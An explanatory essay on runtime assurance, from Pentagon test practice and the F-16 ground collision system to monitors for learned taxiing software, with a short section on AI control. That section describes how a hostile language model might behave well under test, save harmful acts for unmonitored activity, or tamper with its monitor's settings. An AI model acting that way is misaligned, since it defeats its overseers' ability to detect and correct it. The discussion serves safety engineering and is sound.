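# Runtime Assurance in Defense and the Monitoring of Deployed Frontier AI: Which Lessons Transfer

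## Why testing before use is not enough

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it operates, with the power to override it or switch it to a safer mode. Engineers working for the US military adopted it for aircraft whose software could do more than anyone could prove safe in advance. Developers of large AI models now monitor those models in use for much the same reason, since they can test only a sample of a model's behavior before release. Military experience with monitors, fallbacks and adversaries may not all carry over to software that writes text and runs commands, but both fields start from the same difficulty: testing can establish little about a learned system.

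### Testing against fixed requirements

Verification before fielding means establishing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its requirements before it enters use. The Pentagon built its practice around aircraft and other hardware. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) describes the process in the Department of the Air Force (DAF). A program office writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. Engineers then run developmental tests, which check the system against its contract and technical specifications. In the operational tests that follow, representative crews use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, and the testers judge whether it can do its mission. A system that fails this stage returns to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the units.

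Testing before use works if the requirements don't change, the tests sample the situations that matter, and the deployed system is the one that was tested. The National Academies committee credited the process with about 70 years of good results on most Air Force weapons, but found that it fails for AI.

One reason testing before use is not enough is that there are too many possible situations to test. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos et al., 2013) calls exhaustive testing of adaptive software impossible. Twenty inputs with ten settings each give 10^20 combinations. A simulator that ran a million of them every second would need about three million years, and a single camera image has far more than twenty inputs. Conventional software also has too many inputs to try them all, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote, so testers can read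 the code, group the inputs that it treats alike and try one from each group. They cannot group inputs this way for a neural network, which learns its behavior from data. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) points out that slight changes in a network's input, from sensor noise or an attacker, can upset its output.

Another problem is that nobody can write down a system's requirements in full. Developers often train a system with a reward that is only a stand-in for what they want. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a program that seems to have learned to reach a goal square on a grid but has really learned to reach green squares. The program will pass any test in which the goal is green.

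Testing before use also falls short because fielded models are retrained. The National Academies committee considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. It described the remedy as a cycle of monitoring the model's performance, collecting the cases it handles badly, retraining, evaluating and redeploying. Each cycle produces a somewhat different system, so last year's fielding decision applied to an earlier version of the model. The cycle also makes developmental testing harder to distinguish from operational testing. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the committee that the office's trusted test designs were insufficient for AI, that it had no equivalents yet, and that "How much testing is enough?" was still an open question.

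### What a clean record proves

For a fixed system under fixed conditions, that question has a numerical answer. Suppose a system fails with unknown probability p on each use, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

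For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A hundred clean trials rule out failure rates above about 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 clean trials.

The requirement of 300,000 trials assumes no failures, and a single failure raises it to about 474,000. Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 uses would complete 300,000 trials without a failure only one time in twenty, and a system with a tenth of that failure rate would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

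Flight testing cannot reach such numbers. The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base flies a little over 1,900 test missions a year, by the National Academies count, so at one trial per mission it would need more than 150 years. A mission can contain many trials, and simulation adds more, but simulated runs are useful only to the extent that the simulator matches the world. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema 2017), a briefing for the Pentagon's advanced research agency DARPA, cited the RAND Corporation's estimate that testing driverless cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The 3/n rule alone gives a smaller figure. US drivers kill somewhat more than one person per 100 million miles, so a little under 300 million driverless miles without a death would rule out a higher death rate than theirs, but showing that the cars are modestly better than human drivers takes far more.

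The rule also requires that the trials come from the conditions of real use. Three hundred thousand clean landings in good weather put no bound on the rate of failure in fog. Ellis and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy on a test set breeds overconfidence because it assumes that future data will resemble past data. In war, an enemy works to make that assumption false. Retraining also sets the count of trials back toward zero, unless the developer can show that the change did not affect the tested behavior.

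### The Pentagon's turn to runtime checks

The idea of catching failures in operation is older than the current wave of AI. Clark and colleagues trace the term "runtime assurance" to work on flight control by Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin around 2002. They note that the approach resembles Carnegie Mellon University's Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller backs up an advanced one. The idea's place in Pentagon planning changed in the 2010s.

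*Technology Horizons*, a 2010 U.S. Air Force plan for two decades of research, called the lack of methods for "certifiable trust" the greatest technical barrier to gaining from autonomy in the near to middle term. It proposed better verification as the solution, and thought that researchers could develop it within a decade. It also warned that adversaries might field autonomous systems without waiting for certification, and gain capabilities that the United States was denying itself.

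Three years later, the study by Clark and colleagues for the Air Force Research Laboratory went further toward replacing tests than any other Pentagon document of the period. They argued that if a runtime mechanism could provably keep a system within bounds, the military might "reduce the reliance on comprehensive off-line verification" and move the burden of proof to that mechanism. They listed problems they thought could be solved only at run time, including unanticipated encounters with other vehicles and system modes that nobody had tested. They hoped to give up exhaustive verification of the complex part of the system, but engineers would still verify the bounds before fielding, using formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about a model of the system.

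An undated Pentagon page, the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification*, takes a similar view. It presents runtime monitoring as a possible alternative because, it says, statistical tests do not provide enough assurance for machines in unstructured environments.

The department's formal strategy was more conservative. In 2015 a working group from across the services published a plan for testing autonomy, which Young (2016) presented to a conference of testers in *Autonomy Test & Evaluation Verification & Validation (ATEVV) Challenge Area*. The plan had five goals: testable requirements, evidence built into the design, evidence accumulated from research through operational testing, runtime prediction and recovery, and reusable arguments for safety. The runtime check was thus a supplement to other test and verification work, which was itself underfunded.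 By Young's figures, only 6 to 9% of autonomy development went to new methods of test and verification.

DARPA then made the combination a research program. In August 2017 it announced Assured Autonomy, which was aimed at systems that keep learning after deployment, a case existing standards did not cover (DARPA, 2017). DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines the program's central term, "continual assurance", as a provisional safety case made at design time, which engineers then monitor, update and evaluate in operation. *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017) lists the program's goals, which included scaling design-time assurance to larger systems, reducing the overhead of operation-time assurance, and requiring fewer trials. The program thus treated runtime checks as a supplement to testing that might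 also let developers do less of it.

By 2023 the National Academies committee was recommending continuous testing throughout a system's life, but not as a replacement for testing before fielding. It agreed with the Pentagon's operational testers that every substantive update to a lethal or safety-critical system needs an operational test before fielding, if necessary a short one in a realistic simulation. Its idea of monitoring also differs from that of the 2013 study. The committee wanted instruments that detect when a model has drifted from its expected performance so that developers can retrain it, not instruments that take control of the system. It warned that detecting drift and retraining are no substitute for the safety systems around a fielded model. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) now includes iterative evaluation in its guidance.

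### Monitor, switch and fallback

Runtime assurance is attractive because it reduces how much of a system must be verified. Engineers add three components around the monitored system, which is the capable but unverified component. A monitor checks whether the monitored system's behavior is acceptable. If it isn't, a switch transfers control to a fallback, which does something simpler and safer, such as a recovery maneuver or a halt. Nobody in this history proposed fielding an unverified system by relying on a monitor that was also unverified.

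In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the main controller proposes an input, and the monitor searches ahead for any resulting path that would violate the system's specification. If it finds one, the backup controller applies a sequence of inputs guaranteed to keep the system safe. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), engineers at the aviation firm Collins Aerospace accept that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, so the surrounding design has to stop that behavior from affecting safety.

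A runtime monitor can prevent harm only if it acts early enough. Clark and colleagues consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. Some positions lead to a violation whichever way the monitored aircraft turns, so a monitor that waits for such a position acts too late. It has to act while the aircraft is still in the safe set, the states from which the fallback can keep it out of harm.

Dividing the system can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the monitored system attempts something harmful in at most 1 use in 1,000, and the monitor misses at most 1 harmful act in 100. If the two errors are independent, harm gets through in at most 1 use in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 clean uses would support the first figure, and 300 harmful acts, all caught, would support the second. (Each figure has 95% confidence, so confidence that both hold is about 90%. Raising it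 to 95% would take about 3,700 clean uses and 370 caught acts.) The undivided system would need 300,000 clean trials to support the same overall limit. The saving shrinks when the errors are correlated, as when fog confuses a learned vision system and also obscures the monitor's camera view. The fallback needs its own evidence too, because a correct alarm doesn't prevent harm if the recovery fails.

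A monitor's misses are the harmful acts it checks but does not flag, and its false alarms are the harmless acts it flags. Its coverage is the share of the system's activity that it checks. Suppose a system performs a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has 90% coverage and flags 80% of the harmful acts it checks and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the monitor catches about seven harmful acts, misses about two, and does not check one. It also raises about 900 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A better detector would still not catch harmful acts outside the monitor's coverage, and a team that tires of false alarms may stop reading alarms, including the real ones.

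The timing of monitoring also matters. Inline monitoring can stop an action before it takes effect, but it has to finish its check in the time available, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. After-the-fact monitoring can use slower and more careful methods. It suits harms that someone can still reverse or contain, unlike a missile strike.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then train further to follow instructions and decline some requests. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, so its output can delete a file, send a message or change a program.

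Developers test frontier AI systems extensively before release, but they face the Pentagon's difficulties in a worse form. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts just ten tokens long, far too many to test, and real prompts can be as long as a book. The requirements are also harder to state than those for an aircraft. A rule such as "help with chemistry homework but not with weapons" doesn't give testers a precise boundary to check. Developers also revise their models often, and users keep finding uses that nobody planned for.

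Even a small failure rate matters at high volume. A service that answers 100 million requests a day and fails on 1 in 100,000 fails a thousand times a day. For agents, the risk also grows with the length of the task. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful error, a task of 500 steps has about a 5% chance of containing one. An agent also acts on websites, files and programs that its developer has never seen, so tests before release can hardly reproduce the conditions of real use. Developers therefore also monitor models after release, and their fallbacks are to refuse a request, halt a task or pause a customer's access.

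AI control is research on oversight meant to keep AI use safe even if the model works against its overseers. Ordinary monitoring may already have to deal with hostile outsiders, but it assumes that the monitored system's own faults, however frequent or serious, do not depend on what the monitor covers. Control researchers drop that assumption and ask whether the safeguards would hold if the model were hostile, without needing to believe that it is. Such a model might recognize tests and behave well in them, in which case no number of clean trials would bound its failure rate in use. It might also save a harmful act for activity the monitor does not cover, or choose the form of the act that the monitor is most likely to pass. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate would then understate the risk. To measure the miss rate for such a model, evaluators need an opponent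 that tries to get harmful acts past the monitor, often another model instructed to do so.

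## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out in an F-16 over the Arizona desert while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A warning voice in the cockpit called out "altitude, altitude". The student's instructor, watching from another jet, radioed the order to recover three times, the last as the student passed 9,000 feet. At about that moment software took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

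Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA jointly developed the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot is the monitored system, the software that predicts a crash is the monitor, and the automatic pull-up is the fallback. The monitor and the fallback both follow rules that engineers wrote, which makes this case easier than most later ones and the clearest example of what a runtime guarantee depends on.

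### The record in service

The latest official count is 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, according to Castrejon's undated Air Force article *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals for the period since the system entered service in late 2014. One of the 12 jets must have carried two pilots. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division still gave these figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

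Counting a save requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. According to Lockheed Martin, the student in the 2016 dive woke during the pull-up and helped with it. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery*, the Air Force's account of the flight, that the instructor learned only from the cockpit recording whether the student or the software had recovered the jet. Popular Science reported two more blackouts over Nevada in 2020. Those pilots also woke and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded, in a statement that Futurism quoted, that they would have been too late on their own.

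A count of saves also omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the recoveries that were unnecessary. Incomplete statistics had already set the program back once. By Shapiro's account, the system worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted it on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the data and found that they lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. Lockheed Martin, citing Air Force statistics, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

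Shapiro reports that the laboratory flew 103 test flights before the system was fielded and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate per recovery is below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence, for dives like those tested. That rate would be poor for a part that operates on every flight. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation requires designers to deal with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A fallback that a whole fleet needs about once a year can be adequate with far less evidence of reliability.

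The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. After one of Taiwan's F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up work on the system. Taiwan and the US have had new flight software to test since July, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

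### From terrain map to pull-up

The F-16 suited this kind of monitor because it is a fly-by-wire aircraft: the pilot's stick sends signals to a computer, and the computer moves the control surfaces. The laboratory could therefore add software to the flight control computer and parts of the avionics, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The pilot's commands already passed through a point where software could replace them. The system then works in a repeating cycle:

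1. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and its altitude, and looks up the surrounding terrain in a digital map stored on board.
2. It computes the path that the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. As long as the path clears the buffer, the pilot's commands go through unchanged.
4. If the path meets the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
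5. It holds the maneuver until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

The second step is the most important part of the design. Auto GCAS predicts the path of the fallback, so it can wait until the fallback is about to stop working. A simpler monitor would extend the aircraft's present course and raise an alarm when that course met the ground, even if a fighter pilot was pointing the aircraft at the ground on purpose to attack a target and had plenty of time to pull up.

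The fifth step keeps the software from releasing the controls as soon as a recovery looks possible again. If it did, a jet with an unconscious pilot would drop back into its dive, and the software would have to take over again a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "latched" for a system that holds its maneuver until a release condition is met. They also distinguish fallbacks that handle an emergency and then return control, as this one does, from those that take over for the rest of the task with a simpler controller.

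The F-16 version has only one recovery maneuver. The engineers chose this over computing the best escape for each situation because they could verify a single fixed maneuver in advance and it needed little computing power. It was also the maneuver pilots had learned to fly themselves. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity strongly improved pilots' opinion of the system.

### A dive at 600 feet per second

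Simple physics gives the height at which the monitor has to act. Suppose an aircraft is descending at v = 600 feet per second. A 5 g pull with the wings level gives a net upward acceleration of about 4 g, because gravity cancels one. That is a = 4 × 32.2 ≈ 129 feet per second squared. Allow a delay of t = 1 second for the system to react and the aircraft to roll upright. The height used is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 600 + 360,000/258 ≈ 600 + 1,400 = 2,000 feet.

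The monitor must therefore act above 2,000 feet, plus a margin. If it acts 100 feet too low, the aircraft is still descending at about 160 feet per second, or 110 miles per hour, when it hits the ground. At 600 feet per second, the aircraft covers those 100 feet in a sixth of a second.

The margin has to cover errors in the map, the measured altitude and the predicted pull. For instance, if the aircraft achieved only 3 g of net acceleration, the recovery would use about 2,460 feet, so a margin of 460 feet would be just enough.

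The calculation assumes the pull acts straight up from the start. In a steep dive, the wings' lift points partly sideways at first, so a real recovery takes more height. As a rough check against the 2016 flight, the formula predicts a loss of about 4,040 feet at 900 feet per second. Fighter Sweep reports that the recovery began at 8,760 feet, and Shapiro reports that the jet went below 4,400 feet, so the actual loss was at least 4,360 feet.

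### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked their requirements in a surprising order for a safety system: do no harm, do not impede the mission, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of each. To do no harm, the recovery must not damage the aircraft, injure the pilot or leave the jet uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. The system must also stay inactive during aerial refueling, at very low speed, when the nose is too high relative to the airflow, and whenever a supporting subsystem has failed. Without that last rule, a navigation fault could lead the software to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

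The designers made each of these exclusions deliberately, accepting that the system would not prevent some crashes, because a monitor that can take over the controls can also cause crashes.

The second priority was to avoid nuisance activations, meaning recoveries when the pilot was in no danger. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them without its protection. A false fly-up close to the ground or in formation can also be dangerous.

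Flight tests alone could not show that nuisance activations were rare enough. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports a little over 141 flight hours in the final program. Even if there had been no nuisance activations in those hours, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on their rate at about one per 47 flight hours. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have about 2,500 nuisance activations a year, compared with roughly one save. The engineers therefore needed a criterion they could apply to every dive.

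The threshold for the F-16 system's automatic recovery comes from a 1995 study in which pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. After each run, the pilots rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured each recovery by the "time available", which is zero for a recovery that would just scrape the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up before less than that remained, so a system that waits until then interrupts only pilots who are not reacting. Aviation Today (2018) reported the same figure and reasoning from a test pilot who had worked on the system.

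In the dive at 600 feet per second, the aircraft descends 900 feet in 1.5 seconds, so the monitor should act between about 2,900 and 2,000 feet. Acting any higher would annoy the pilot, and any lower would be too late. The whole margin for error has to fit in that band, so the system needs accurate terrain data and a predictable maneuver. Pilots can also choose between a normal setting and one with smaller buffers for low-level flying, which gives less protection.

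Low flying was therefore the hard test. According to the Wright-Patterson account, a Lockheed engineer on board the final test flight saw the jet kick up dirt from the desert floor without a nuisance activation. Mark Skoog of NASA recalled in Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that the fighter pilots accepted the logic, reasoning that a pilot with only a split second left to react has evidently misunderstood the situation and should be taken "out of the loop". By that account, senior officials on the ground were harder to convince.

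### Simplex and the safe set

Auto GCAS follows the Simplex architecture, with the pilot as the advanced controller and the fixed pull-up as the simple one. The switch between them depends only on the pilot's commands and the state of the aircraft, not on how the pilot chooses those commands, so the same monitor could work with a human pilot, conventional software or a learned controller. Verifying the monitor gets no harder as the monitored system becomes more complex. Engineers also don't have to verify the monitor again when the monitored system changes, which saves a lot of work if developers keep retraining that system.

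Engineers still have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so Simplex designers try to keep all three simple. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance adds cost, more parts that can fail and more points for a cyberattacker to target. They advise against it if a simple controller can do the job or if engineers can exhaustively verify the complex one. They also want some confidence in the monitored system itself.

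The theory behind the switch distinguishes the safe set from the larger constraint set, which contains every state that currently violates no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it will hit the wall.

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define the safe set formally. Let x be the state of the system, u a command and f(x, u) the state one time step later. A set Ω is safe if it contains no failures and if some control policy π satisfies

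f(x, π(x)) ∈ Ω for every x in Ω.

In words, a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. Such a set is easy to find, since a robot that never moves avoids collisions, but it is hard to find one large enough for the robot to do useful work. In the dive example, the safe set is every combination of height H and descent speed v for which H is at least v·t + v²/(2a). The set depends on the fallback, so a weaker pull-up or a longer delay makes it smaller.

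A monitor has to keep the fallback available after every action it permits, because a command given while the aircraft is safe may still take it past the point of recovery. In the procedure Hobbs and colleagues set out, the monitor computes the state that the proposed command would lead to, then simulates the fallback from that state. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can remain safely, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it starts the fallback at once.

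The proof that this works is short. Suppose the system is in the safe set. If the command passes the check, the next state is also in the safe set. If the command fails, the fallback takes over from the current state, where it still works, and keeps the system in the safe set. The same argument applies at the next step, whatever command the monitored system issues.

The simulated path needs to end in a safe state, which depends on the machine. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so designers may use a circle that it can fly indefinitely. For a spacecraft, they may use a safe orbit.

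Engineers can compute the safe set in advance or, as in Auto GCAS, check safety by simulation during operation. Computing it in advance leaves less work for the onboard computer but becomes intractable for complicated systems. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

The fallback is harder to design when there are multiple hazards. The related system for avoiding midair collisions considers nine maneuvers, one of which might steer a low-flying jet into the ground. A combined system can rule that maneuver out, but Hobbs and colleagues note that combining the systems adds considerable cost and time. The alternative is a separate monitor for each hazard, with a switch that deals with the most urgent hazard first. Each monitor is easier to verify, but the aircraft may, for example, cross a no-fly boundary while avoiding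 the ground.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch either passes a command or replaces it entirely. This suits a fighter, where the pilot wants no interference until the last moment, but in other machines a hard switch can wear out parts or jolt passengers. If the system keeps crossing the threshold, control may also switch back and forth between the two controllers. A barrier-function filter avoids hard switching by adjusting the command.

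The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each moment the filter picks the available command u that is closest to the requested one and satisfies

dh/dt + k·h ≥ 0,

where k is a positive constant. (The general form allows other increasing functions of h that are zero at zero.) Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly, so almost any command is acceptable. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all.

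For example, a car moving toward a wall at v = 60 feet per second, with brakes that can slow it by at most 24 feet per second squared, needs 60²/48 = 75 feet to stop. Let d be the distance to the wall and h = 48d − v², which is zero when the car has just enough room to stop. With k = 1 per second, the condition limits the car's acceleration at this speed to 0.4d − 54 feet per second squared. At 150 feet from the wall the limit is +6, so the driver can hold a steady 60 feet per second. At 120 feet the limit is −6, so the filter brakes gently. If the car were still moving at 60 feet per second at 75 feet, the filter would apply the full 24. A Simplex switch would do nothing until about 75 feet and then brake as hard as possible.

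The filter is gentler because it intervenes earlier, but early interventions are a nuisance to a fighter pilot. A larger k delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) argue in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that research on ground collision avoidance has paid too little attention to this problem. They adapt a form of barrier function to the main flight parameters to keep the filter from interfering with the pilot.

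Most of the difficulty is in choosing h. Distance to the wall alone would not work, because braking changes the car's speed first and its distance only later, so the condition would not limit the command. The function must also leave at least one acceptable command at every point in the safe set. In the car example, full braking always qualifies because h accounts for the stopping distance.

Such filters can handle commands from people the operator has no reason to trust. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, lets outside users run their own code on its robots over the internet. A barrier-function filter adjusts the robots' movements just enough to prevent collisions, and the staff do not try to verify the code.

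### What the guarantee depends on

The proof for a runtime monitor holds only under its assumptions. As Hsu and colleagues put it, a safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a system will avoid a particular class of failure. Auto GCAS works because four conditions hold, at least approximately:

- **Known physics.** Engineers can predict how an F-16 responds to a roll and a pull. Where they are unsure, they can put bounds on the error and require the recovery to work throughout that range, at the cost of a smaller safe set. If the aircraft departs from the model by more than the bounds, the guarantee no longer applies.
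- **A measurable state.** Instruments report position, speed and attitude, and the map supplies the height of the ground. Danger then becomes a comparison between two heights. The instruments can fail, so the system also checks their readings and stays inactive if it finds a fault.
- **A recovery that nearly always works.** There is usually open air above a diving jet, and climbing into it is almost never the wrong thing to do. The main exceptions, such as low speed, are few enough for the designers to list.
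- **A monitored system that is not trying to defeat the monitor.** A pilot who blacks out does not choose a moment when the system is inactive, or a place where the map is wrong.

The fourth condition is needed because the proof covers any command that the monitored system sends through the monitor, even a malicious one, but doesn't cover interference with the monitor's sensors, map or settings. The F-16's designers gave the pilot an override, an off switch and a choice of buffers because a pilot wants to survive and may notice a fault that the software has missed. The same controls would be a weakness if the monitored system were a hostile program, such as a language-model agent able to change its monitor's settings.

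## Learned software on aircraft

Auto GCAS detects danger by comparing the aircraft's measured altitude with the ground height on a stored map. An aircraft that taxis down a runway by camera has no such map, and it relies on learned software to estimate its distance from the painted centerline. A monitor that used the same estimate could not detect errors in it, so the monitor needs an independent way to find the aircraft's position.

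A team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built such a monitor in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the program's results website, the vehicle was Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

### A network that steers by camera

In a system of this type, a camera on the wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters and the angle between its nose and the centerline in degrees. He and Schumann explain in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* that a simple conventional controller turns these two numbers into steering commands. The example network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.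 It reads images of 360 by 200 pixels in three colors, or 216,000 numbers per image.

The usual tests for aviation software are little help with such a network. Testers of conventional flight software check that they have exercised every part of the code, since an unexercised part may contain a function that nobody asked for. Tests cover all of a neural network too easily for this check to mean anything. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), who led the Collins work, points out that full coverage can't reveal unintended behavior or gaps in the training data. Cofer considers vision networks the hardest to verify because they are so large and nobody can state their requirements precisely.

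Collins Aerospace therefore left the network unverified and added four monitors. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline by conventional means. The GPS monitor, which has priority, adds up satellite measurements of the aircraft's velocity. The vision monitor finds the painted line with ordinary edge and pattern detection, and takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error. The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and the system uses it only when the other two are unavailable. The fourth, the network confidence monitor, checks whether the current camera image resembles the images in the training data.

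This order of preference reflects how quickly errors grow. Suppose the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 meters per second and the measured acceleration by 0.01 meters per second squared. After t seconds, the errors in position are

GPS: 0.05·t, and inertial: ½ · 0.01 · t².

The GPS and inertial estimates are both off by half a meter after 10 seconds. After a minute, the GPS estimate is off by 3 meters and the inertial estimate by 18. The vision monitor finds the line again in each image, so its errors do not build up over time. The system uses the vision estimate to reset the GPS position, and starts the inertial monitor from the better of the two.

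A selector continually picks the position estimate with the smallest estimated error. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof that the logic meets them. The proof covers how the command is chosen but doesn't show that the position estimate is accurate.

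The slow command is meant to avoid unnecessary stops, the equivalent of the F-16's nuisance activations. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 meters of the centerline, and its estimated distance from the line may be wrong by 2 meters. It is heading outward at an angle of 10 degrees, and its brakes slow it by 2 meters per second squared. At 10 meters per second, it needs 25 meters to stop and drifts 4.3 meters sideways, so the manager has to halt it once the estimated distance reaches 10 − 2 − 4.3 = 3.7 meters. At 5 meters per second, it needs about 6 meters to stop and drifts 1.1 meters, so the manager can wait until 6.9 meters. Slowing down early gives the network time to correct itself and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty.

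The example also suggests that the aircraft still needs the network, even though three simpler methods can find the centerline. A position estimate that may be off by 2 meters is accurate enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway but too rough to steer by.

### Deliberately bad networks

To test the design, the team needed networks that would perform poorly, so it trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Collins Aerospace reports that the monitors kept the aircraft safe by commanding it to slow or halt, depending on its predicted distance from the centerline.

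The team presented these runs as demonstrations and did not report the number of runs, misses or stops. The claim that slowing down reduces unnecessary stopping is therefore based on the logic of the design rather than a measured rate. The runs show that the parts worked together and that the monitors could catch at least some deviations with a realistic cause.

Teams from Collins Aerospace, the contractor SGT and the University of California, Berkeley worked with Boeing on related tests in a simulator and on a small test aircraft, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). When something disturbed or blocked the camera feed, the safety software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. When an obstacle appeared, the software steered the aircraft around it. The program's manager, Sandeep Neema, thought the technology still needed important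 work before real use, including covering more hazards and responding to them better.

A fighter in the air cannot simply stop, and the Air Force was already preparing to let learned software fly one.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which began in 2019, used it to test learned software in dogfights (combat at visual range). This software, which the program calls "AI agents", consists of flight controllers, not language models.

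Flights with learned software began in December 2022. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* counts 12 flight tests that month, shared between DARPA's program and an Air Force Research Laboratory program on combat at longer range. The opponents were simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that four organizations supplied the dogfighting agents and that the flights had no major problems but differed from simulation in some ways.

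DARPA's program made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024), during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, first in defensive maneuvers and then in nose-to-nose attacks. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

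The agents had two layers of protection. The first was a set of automatic "safety trips", which monitor over 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force had proven this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for learned software in 2022. The second layer was the safety pilots, who could disconnect the agent at any time.

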